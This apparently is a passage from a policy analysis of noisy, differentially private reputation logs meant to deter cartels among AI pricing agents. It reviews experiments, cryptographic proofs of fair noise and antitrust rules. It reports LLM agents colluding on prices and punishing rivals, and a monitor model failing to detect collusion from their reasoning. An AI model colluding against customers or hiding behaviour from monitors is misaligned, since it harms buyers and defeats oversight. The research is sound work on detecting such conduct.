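With their payoffs, this difference is 29 percentage points when entries are exact and 37 points when 10% are wrong. Players must react more strongly to noisier entries because cheating changes those entries less often. If 40% of entries were wrong, as they are at an ε of about 0.4, the required difference would be 146 points. That is impossible, so players would have to use more than the latest entry.

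People tend to do the opposite and react less to information they trust less. Aoyagi and colleagues found that players responded more strongly to exact information than to noisy entries. They cite a similar result from Matsushima and Toyama in 2013, who compared private signals that were right 90% or 60% of the time. Players cooperated more when the signals were more accurate, and responded to them more strongly. If agents behave like this, heavy noise could weaken deterrence because cheating would be less likely to produce a bad entry and partners would react less when it did.

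Two older experiments added noise more directly to sellers' information. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette, Holcomb and Nelson (1997) studied a market with two sellers and, half of the time, randomly altered the output figure each seller saw for the other. Holcomb and Nelson concluded that this significantly affected the market. Feinberg and Snyder (2002) occasionally altered the payoffs that players saw, and found less collusion when they did not later reveal which figures they had changed. In both experiments, the two players could see different information, so neither tested a log in which all readers see the same entry.

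### When errors occur together

An operator could also add noise in a way that reveals cheating. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested two public records in which each entry was wrong 20% of the time. In one, the errors were independent. In the other, the two players' entries always matched when the players made the same choice, and the errors were independent only when their choices differed.

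Viewed separately, the entries look equally unreliable in both records, with an ε of about 1.4 each. But in the correlated record, two different entries prove that only one player cheated. They differ 68% of the time when only one player cheats and never when both cooperate. Together, the entries therefore have a γ of at least 0.68, which is very little protection. An operator should check the guarantee for the whole log, because readers can sometimes detect cheating by comparing entries even when no single entry reveals it.

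The two records should have led to very different behaviour. The game continued with probability 0.8, and Bao and colleagues chose payoffs that made full cooperation an equilibrium when errors were correlated but allowed no cooperative equilibrium based on the public record when they were independent. Players could also chat for two minutes before each game, as members of a cartel might.

More than half of the players given the correlated record understood its value and used strategies based on it. Most of these players cooperated until the two entries differed and then cheated for the rest of the game. Even so, cooperation was no higher than with independent errors. The strict strategy led to many punishments, while players with independent errors gave one another the benefit of the doubt. A flaw in the noise may therefore help a human cartel less than the theory predicts, though agents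 that follow the theory more closely could exploit it better.

Bao and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with independent errors. Players who could chat beforehand cooperated at a high rate in the first round, but cooperation then fell steadily, so talking can help players start an agreement without giving them a reason to keep it.

### Contributions announced with noise

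Most of these experiments kept the same two people together for many rounds, whereas clients often use a log to judge agents they have never met. Aoyagi and colleagues summarise 2009 results from Duffy and Ochs, who had players meet a different member of a small group every round, with no record of that person's earlier choices. Players could not sustain cooperation, even in groups where it was theoretically possible. This suggests that strangers need some kind of record to cooperate, but doesn't show how accurate it must be.

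Dekel, Cummings and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*, came closer to testing how the proposal would affect honest participants. They applied differential privacy to announcements of what people had given. The 328 participants played seven rounds in fixed groups of eight, and in each round every player divided $10 between a personal account and a group account. A dollar in the group account was worth less to the player than a dollar in the personal account, but more to the group as a whole.

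At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid everyone for it. Each player stood facing the group while an experimenter read aloud a noisy version of their contribution. The amount of noise varied from round to round, and players did not know in advance that it would. The seven levels corresponded roughly to ε = 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.3 and no noise.

People gave only slightly more when the announcement was more accurate. A 1% increase in e^ε raised contributions by an estimated 0.07% (standard error 0.01). By comparison, a 1% increase in what it cost a player to provide $1 to the others reduced contributions by 0.23%.

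If the elasticity were the same at every noise level, reducing ε from 2 to 0.4 would lower contributions by about 11%. *Privacy Elasticity* (Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports an elasticity of 0.06 from the first round alone, when nobody had yet seen another noise level, so players were not simply reacting to the contrast between rounds. That estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 0.03.

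The experiment measures how people respond to being seen. The announcement came after the last round, so nobody could reward a generous player or refuse to work with a selfish one. Players had only embarrassment or approval to consider, and an agent may not care about either. The 11% drop is therefore only limited encouragement for an operator who wants to add noise without losing honest cooperation. The experiment did not test how much noise can be added before reputation stops supporting cooperation when future business depends on it.

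### Pricing programs and noisy demand

Early experiments with pricing programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that such programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, even when demand varies randomly. In their experiments, each program could see both sellers' exact prices from the previous round, so random demand did not hide price cuts.

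Calvano and colleagues later removed this advantage in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021). They placed Q-learning programs in a market like Green and Porter's, where sellers see only the market price. Given enough time, the programs still learned to collude. They punished low prices with temporary price wars, sometimes when weak demand alone had caused the low price. This suggests that programs can find price-war strategies by themselves, although the noise came from the market rather than from a log with an ε chosen by an operator.

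Q-learning is now mainly of historical interest as a model of commercial agents, partly because it learns slowly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* trained Q-learning programs until each program's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Language models can price sensibly much sooner because they already have some knowledge of markets.

Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, tested noise with pairs of agents based on a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Each unit cost $1 to produce. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was $1.93. The agents started near the competitive price and set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The researchers measured collusion by the share of the possible collusive profit the agents earned, where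 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Random change in each agent's demand | Share of collusive profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.442 | 0.306 to 0.578 |
| Up to 15% | 0.483 | 0.336 to 0.630 |
| Up to 35% | 0.453 | 0.290 to 0.616 |
| Up to 50% | 0.461 | 0.317 to 0.605 |

Riemer and colleagues conclude that noise does not appear to prevent collusion and may make it worse. With 20 runs per condition, the results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of 50% noise ranges from a fall of about 0.18 to a rise of about 0.22.

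More importantly, the noise changed how much each agent sold, but the prompt still listed the competitor's exact price for every round. Unlike Green and Porter's firms, an agent whose sales fell could check whether its rival had undercut it. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if noise were added to the log. The result is a reason not to add noise to sales figures while leaving exact prices visible.

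### Hiding prices from one seller

The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* did change what agents could see of a rival's prices. They used the same kind of market, with a larger DeepSeek-R1 model and a δ of 0.95 in the instructions. In the baseline, both sellers saw each other's past prices. In the comparison, one seller saw its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The researchers ran each condition ten times, and later ran each five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

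| Model | Who saw the rival's prices | Average price | Above the competitive price | Share of collusive profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both sellers | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One seller | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Both sellers | $2.31 | 57% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | One seller | $2.09 | 42% | 83% |

The last column is calculated from the market's demand formula, assuming that both sellers charged the average price. With full information, the GPT-5-mini sellers charged well above the monopoly price of about $1.92 and lost so many customers that they would have earned little more than in competition. Hiding prices from one of them lowered the average price, which helped customers but also brought the sellers closer to the most profitable price. Only the DeepSeek sellers clearly lost collusive profit.

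Hiding one seller's view also differs from adding noise to a shared log, which gives both sellers the same weak evidence. Here, one seller had exact evidence and the other had none from the record. In a typical DeepSeek run, the seller that could see both prices noticed that its rival stayed at $1.60 whatever happened, and took advantage by settling at $1.55.

The seller that could not see prices could still have detected a rival's price cut from its own sales. Demand in this market had no random element, so a rival's cut from $1.60 to $1.55 would have reduced the seller's sales by about 9% if its own price stayed the same. The DeepSeek agent did not respond to the drop in sales. Some of the fall from 22% to 7% may therefore reflect how poorly this model interpreted its sales, and a more capable agent might interpret them better.

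### High prices without enforcement

The theorems about noise apply to agreements that members keep because they fear punishment. An agent may also charge high prices out of habit or because it misunderstands the market, and noise in the log would not necessarily change that. When Riemer and colleagues told their agents to avoid collusion, the agents colluded less successfully (their average share of collusive profit fell from 0.442 to 0.188), but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90.

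Other models respond differently to such instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, patient GPT-5-mini sellers told to avoid collusion charged $1.04, 29% below the competitive price and barely above cost. Experiments on different models could therefore produce opposite results.

Riemer and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity while it was choosing a price, using patterns taken from earlier decisions that had raised or lowered future profits. Depending on the alteration, the share of collusive profit ranged from 0.013 to 0.781, although the agents could still see exact prices. This shows that an agent's tendencies can matter as much as its information. A marketplace operator usually can't alter other companies' models this way, but it could require the models to pass a test of pricing behaviour before joining.

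Reading the agents' reasoning would not have revealed the change. Another language model read it and put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34%, whether the agents were pricing competitively or close to the monopoly level. Tests of a noisy log would have to measure prices and profits, because agents' explanations may stay the same when their behaviour changes.

Collusion also depends on the type and number of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled into stable collusion within 1,000 periods, even though both could see exact prices. Average prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above it when it was still learning. Five identical language models also failed to collude. Experiments with two copies of one model may therefore overstate how much collusion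 there is for noise to prevent.

### A direct test

None of these experiments measures both collusion and honest cooperation in one population of agents with a single noisy log. The games with people include no customers whom cooperation could harm, so they can represent either collusion or honest cooperation. Dekel and colleagues studied only contributions to a group, and the experiments with pricing programs studied only sellers. Tewolde and colleagues tested language models in cooperative games with accurate records. Comparing these studies can't show whether noise affects cartels more than honest partners, because the players, payoffs and sources of information all differ.

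A direct test would give the same agents two tasks. In one, they would set prices for customers, and in the other, they would decide whether to deliver work that strangers had paid for. Researchers would first give both tasks the same payoffs and pattern of meetings, to check the prediction that noise then affects them equally. They could then use realistic payoffs and let clients change suppliers, which might reveal a difference.

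Both tasks would need one condition with an exact log and another with no log. The students who saw no signal still earned 27% of the surplus, so a comparison with zero would have overstated the signal's contribution. The researchers would also have to control what sellers learn from their own sales. They could start with sales that reveal nothing about a rival's price, then add realistic sales data to see whether the noise still makes a difference.

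The test would need more runs than existing tests have used. If results varied as much from run to run as they did for Riemer and colleagues, it would take about 65 runs at each noise level to estimate the difference between two levels to within 0.1 of the collusive profit. The best result for the proposal would be a range of ε in which sellers' prices fell to the level seen without a log, while suppliers still delivered more often than without one.

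## Keeping a noisy log trustworthy

Readers can check an exact log for tampering by keeping copies of it or using a blockchain, but these checks show only that an entry hasn't changed since publication. The operator of a noisy log deliberately changes entries before publication and keeps the originals secret. If a false entry makes a supplier look bad, the supplier can't tell whether the entry was changed at random or because a competitor paid for it.

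*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) warns that a dishonest publisher can blame any distortion on the noise. The publisher also has an excuse for keeping the noise secret, because revealing it would reveal the data. Even noise added honestly can cause disputes. In 2021, Alabama sued over the use of differential privacy in the US census, citing the inaccuracies it introduced.

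Readers would not notice modest favouritism by counting entries. At ε = 0.4, a supplier that delivers 90% of its jobs should have about 42 bad entries in 100. If the operator secretly recorded all 100 jobs as delivered before adding the noise, the expected count would fall only to 40, and chance moves the count by about 5 either way.

### Proving that the noise is fair

The operator can prove that it drew the noise honestly without revealing what it drew. Biswas and Cormode's method uses commitments. To commit to an entry x, the operator picks a random number r and publishes g^x × h^r, where g and h are public values. Nobody can work out x from the result, and the operator can't later claim to have committed to a different x unless it solves a mathematical problem believed to be intractable. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their entries, so readers can check a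 total without seeing its parts.

Suppose the operator wants to publish how many of a supplier's 20 sampled jobs were late. Each job has a commitment to 1 if it was late and 0 if it wasn't. To make the noise, the operator chooses a private coin, 0 or 1, and commits to it. The operator then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed value is 0 or 1 and reveals nothing else.

The operator and an outside verifier toss a public coin only after that. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the result. If the public coin is 1, the operator reverses its private coin. The final coin is fair even if the operator rigged the private one, because the operator had to choose the private coin's value before the public toss. The final coin is also secret, because only the operator knows the private coin.

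The operator repeats this many times, adds the final coins to the true count and publishes the total. For example, with four coins (a real log needs far more), private coins 1, 1, 0, 1 and public coins 0, 1, 1, 0 give final coins 1, 0, 1, 1. If two jobs were late, the operator publishes 5. Readers subtract 2, the expected total of four fair coins, and estimate that three jobs were late. The verifier combines all the commitments and checks that they match the published total.

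Biswas and Cormode timed this for a count over a million inputs with 262,144 coins on an eight-core Apple M1 computer, without network delays.

| Step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Proving that each private coin is 0 or 1 | 6.6 |
| Checking those proofs | 6.7 |
| Tossing the public coins | 5.0 |
| Adding up the inputs | 0.2 |
| Checking the published total | 0.3 |

They report these times alongside two values of ε, 1.25 and 0.88, but their formula gives an ε of about 0.054 for that many coins, with γ at about 0.001. The number of coins grows with 1/ε². By the same formula, one count at ε = 0.04 would take about 34 seconds, and 1,000 counts more than nine hours.

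In *VDDP*, Sun and He (2025) built a faster version for whole-number Laplace noise. They write the noise as the difference between two random numbers and draw each binary digit of those numbers with a separate biased coin, so the computation needed grows much more slowly as ε falls. They report that proofs take between a fiftieth and about a four-millionth of the time that Biswas and Cormode's method needs, with the largest gains at small ε. Sun and He estimated any running time above about 2.8 hours, so the most extreme comparisons probably use estimated times for the older method. Their method suits a log designed against cartels because the older method's noise, like Gaussian noise, produces rare readings that are strong evidence against a cheat.

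Neither paper measured how much work it takes to prove randomised responses one by one, but Sun and He's biased coins could be used for this. Ten fair coins make a random number from 0 to 1,023. If the operator flips an entry whenever that number is below 411, it flips 40.1% of entries, which gives an ε of almost exactly 0.4.

A faster alternative is to test statistically whether the noise follows the distribution it should. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) does this for servers that add noise while training a shared model, because its designers consider secure sampling of Gaussian noise too slow for that purpose. The test would not protect sellers in a log, because the operator could draw the right number of flips and then choose which sellers get the bad ones. Sun and He point out that servers can also coordinate their noise so that it looks correct on each server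 separately. In 2026, they reported that an attacker can plant backdoors in privacy software and that outsiders have no practical way to detect them.

Proofs that the noise is fair don't show that the original entries were true. If a client lies about a late delivery, the commitment will still contain the lie. A public list of commitments can also reveal sales, since a seller that undercuts the others will have more commitments. The operator can avoid this by publishing the same number of commitments for every seller, adding commitments to zero where needed, which leave the totals unchanged.

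### Who holds the exact entries

Agents could instead add the noise themselves, so that no operator sees their exact entries. Several servers could also share the work. Each agent would split its entry into random-looking pieces and send one to each server, and nobody could reconstruct the entry without all the pieces.

| Who adds the noise | Who can lie | Who can leak exact entries | Can an authority read the exact log? |
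|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | The operator, unless it proves its noise | The operator | Yes |
| Each agent | Any agent, about its action or its noise | Each agent, about itself | Only if agents keep honest records |
| Several servers | Any server, unless it proves its noise | All the servers acting together | Yes, if all the servers cooperate |

Totals are much less accurate when agents add the noise themselves. In an example that Biswas and Cormode cite, a million people take a survey and the true answer is yes for 1% of them, but each person flips their answer with probability 0.49 (ε = 0.04). The analyst concludes a third of the time that nobody's true answer is yes.

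A few dishonest agents can make this much worse, because correcting for the flips also magnifies their lies. At ε = 0.4, if 5% of agents behave well but always report that they behaved badly, the estimated rate of bad behaviour rises by 15 percentage points. At ε = 0.04, 1% of agents doing the same could raise it by 25 points. In a log of separate entries, every agent could lie in the obvious way, by always reporting good behaviour.

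Cryptography can prevent some of this. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), the agent and a server each supply part of the randomness, and the agent must commit to its part before seeing the server's. In *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling*, Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir (2022) let people prove that they computed a noisy answer correctly from signed data, such as the age on a digital identity card. A supplier could do the same with a delivery receipt signed by its client.

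But commitments and receipts could help a cartel. In Biswas and Cormode's protocol, participants choose the random numbers in their own commitments, so they can open them for anyone. A cartel could require its members to open their price entries every week and treat a refusal as an admission of cheating. The noise would then no longer hide their prices from the cartel. The protocol has no defence against this because it is meant to protect people who want to keep their answers private. An operator could instead have the client in each job, who already knows the price, make the commitment and keep the random number from the seller. But the seller could still show other members a signed contract.

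Splitting the data between servers makes a leak less likely. Biswas and Cormode's protocol keeps entries secret as long as one server is honest, but each server must add enough noise to meet the whole privacy guarantee alone, in case the others add none. With two servers, the standard deviation of the noise is about 41% higher than with one. In Prio and Poplar, two existing systems of this kind, a dishonest server can exclude an honest participant by making that participant's entry fail the validity check. The protocol prevents this, but its check takes roughly ten times as long.

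A competition authority has good reason to want an exact copy kept somewhere, because noise that hides undercutting from a cartel also hides suspicious pricing from investigators. The US government's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is a precedent for such access. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage must give the government access to its records and data and let it inspect the software's code. The operator of an agent log could open the published commitments to prove that it had not edited the copy it handed over. The exact copy would also be useful to a cartel, so the operator could encrypt it and split the key with an independent auditor.

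### Bad entries that nobody can contest

The noise adds bad entries to honest agents' records, and the agents cannot show clients that these entries are false. At ε = 0.4, a supplier that delivers every job gets about 40 such entries in 100.

An appeals process would undo the effect of the noise. If suppliers could remove every false bad entry by proving that they delivered, only true ones would remain. The log would then show bad entries for 60% of cheats and no honest agents, which is far more information than a patient cartel needs. Even if suppliers removed only half of the false entries, a cheat would be three times as likely as an honest agent to have a bad entry, equivalent to an ε of at least 1.1. A cartel could also require its members to appeal, and punish anyone who didn't.

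The operator can still let agents correct mistakes in the exact record, such as a client's false complaint, before drawing the noise. Once an entry is public, changing it after a successful appeal would reveal the truth about that job. The log therefore needs a short delay for disputes before each entry becomes public and final.

### Averaging one hundred answers

Readers can average out fresh noise in a total just as they can in a single entry. Suppose a seller repeatedly asks how many of a rival's sales last week were below the usual price, and the operator adds new Laplace noise with ε = 0.4 to each answer. The table shows what the seller learns by averaging the answers and rounding to the nearest whole number.

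| Answers averaged | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of finding the exact count | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 18% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | about 35% | 4 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 84% | 40 |

The last column uses the basic composition rule. An operator that promised a total ε of 2 for each sale could give only five answers before having to refuse any more questions about that week's sales. A rival could use up all five on the first morning, leaving none for honest clients.

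As with single entries, the remedy is to draw the noise once and store it. If the operator has published commitments to the random values it used, it can't redraw them without being detected.

Different questions about the same sales still use up the privacy budget. If the operator gives separate noisy answers for seller A, seller B and the two together, readers can subtract B's figure from the total to get a second estimate for A. Publishing a fixed set of noisy figures is safer, because readers can do their own arithmetic on them without any further loss of privacy. The same problem arises if several registries record one job and each adds its own noise. Registries like those Xiong and colleagues found on three blockchains would have to share one noise draw or divide the budget between them.

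### Fake identities

Limits on queries per reader don't work if one reader can open many accounts. If the noise is drawn separately for each account, one query from each of a hundred accounts is as useful as a hundred queries from one account, and cartel members can get the same result by pooling their answers. Storing a single noisy answer and giving it to every reader solves both problems, because everyone then holds the same figure.

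Fake identities are harder to stop when they belong to the agents in the log. A supplier that delivered 50 of 100 real jobs can raise its apparent delivery rate to 95% by paying itself for 900 imaginary ones. The noise doesn't prevent this, and it makes unusual patterns in the record harder to see.

Noise also rewards suppliers that abandon unlucky identities. Suppose an unreliable supplier delivers half its jobs, opens 20 identities, completes ten jobs under each and keeps the one with the best record. On average, that identity has about two bad entries in ten. In an exact log, it would look worse than a supplier that delivers 95% of the time, which averages one bad entry in 20. With noise at ε = 0.4, the reliable supplier averages about four bad entries in ten, so the unreliable one looks better. The operator could verify owners, charge for new identities, or ignore an identity until it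 has a long record.

Multiple identities also weaken the privacy guarantee. If a seller cuts its price under ten names, ten entries can change at once, and the group privacy rule multiplies ε by ten. To hide the price cut, the operator has to protect the owner's ten entries as a single item, which again requires knowing which agents belong to whom.

### Existing rules on blurred market data

Competition authorities have usually relied on simpler methods, such as combining firms' figures or delaying their release. In 1996, US policy statements on health care created a safe harbour for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and readers could not be able to identify any provider's prices. The Department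 of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July.

In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors and advised firms to consult the statutes and case law instead (American Action Forum, *Guidance on Business Collaborations*, 2026). On 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible new guidance (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells lists algorithmic pricing and data sharing among the topics on which the agencies sought comments.

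Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* explains that under the European Commission's July 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms that pool their data should in principle see only their own figures and the final aggregate. The law firm Steptoe advises trade associations to combine members' data so that members cannot separate it again.

An exact average from five firms can fail that test. If the firms are the same size and one cuts its price by 10%, the average falls by 2%. As with exact sales totals, any four members can pool their figures to find the fifth's, so the average does not satisfy differential privacy at any finite ε with a small γ. Adding enough noise to satisfy it would make the average useless. If prices can be anywhere from $50 to $150, one of the five firms can move the average by $20, and ε = 0.04 would require Laplace noise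 with a standard deviation of about $700. With 5,000 firms, the required standard deviation would be about 70 cents.

The US government alleged that landlords shared confidential data through RealPage's software and used it to align their rents. RealPage's lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's past use of "aggregated and anonymized" data had lowered rents. The settlement terms, which the US Department of Justice published in November 2025, restrict the data's age, geography and use. The software generally can't use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.

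RealPage may still use such data to train its models if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The settlement treats lease data at least 16 months old as inactive, because only about 7% of leases run more than a year. Existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on nonpublic data can't distinguish areas within the country. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four, and a monitor will check compliance for at least the first three.

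A federal judge has approved the settlement, WSOC-TV reports. The court then approved the government's related settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In June it entered a judgment that included a $7 million payment by another landlord, LivCor, to settle with nine states (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

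Releasing records a year late would not by itself stop patient members from enforcing a cartel agreement. Suppose the two sellers in the running example set prices weekly and see exact records 52 weeks late. A seller that undercuts gains 0.2 a week for 53 weeks, then loses 0.4 every week after that. Full collusion holds if δ^53 is at least one third, which requires a weekly δ of at least about 0.98. Members with a δ of 0.99 could therefore enforce their agreement with exact year-old records, but not with a current noisy log at ε = 0.04 if the log were their only source of information.

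### What a stated ε would add

A rule that specified ε would apply the same test to groups of any size and account for readers who pool their figures or already know most of the data. The operator could also prove compliance, whereas deciding whether members could separate an average into its parts often takes judgement. The rule would also have to specify the protected item, γ and the total for all releases.

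Regulators would still have to decide how small ε should be. The US Department of Justice says that suitable limits on nonpublic data depend on the industry and the facts, and the cartel thresholds depend on profits and patience in each market. A limit on ε also covers only what a release reveals. Landlords using software that favoured price increases could still raise rents together without learning anything about one another from a log. The RealPage settlement separately regulates the software's behaviour, for instance by requiring limits on price increases and decreases to be symmetrical.
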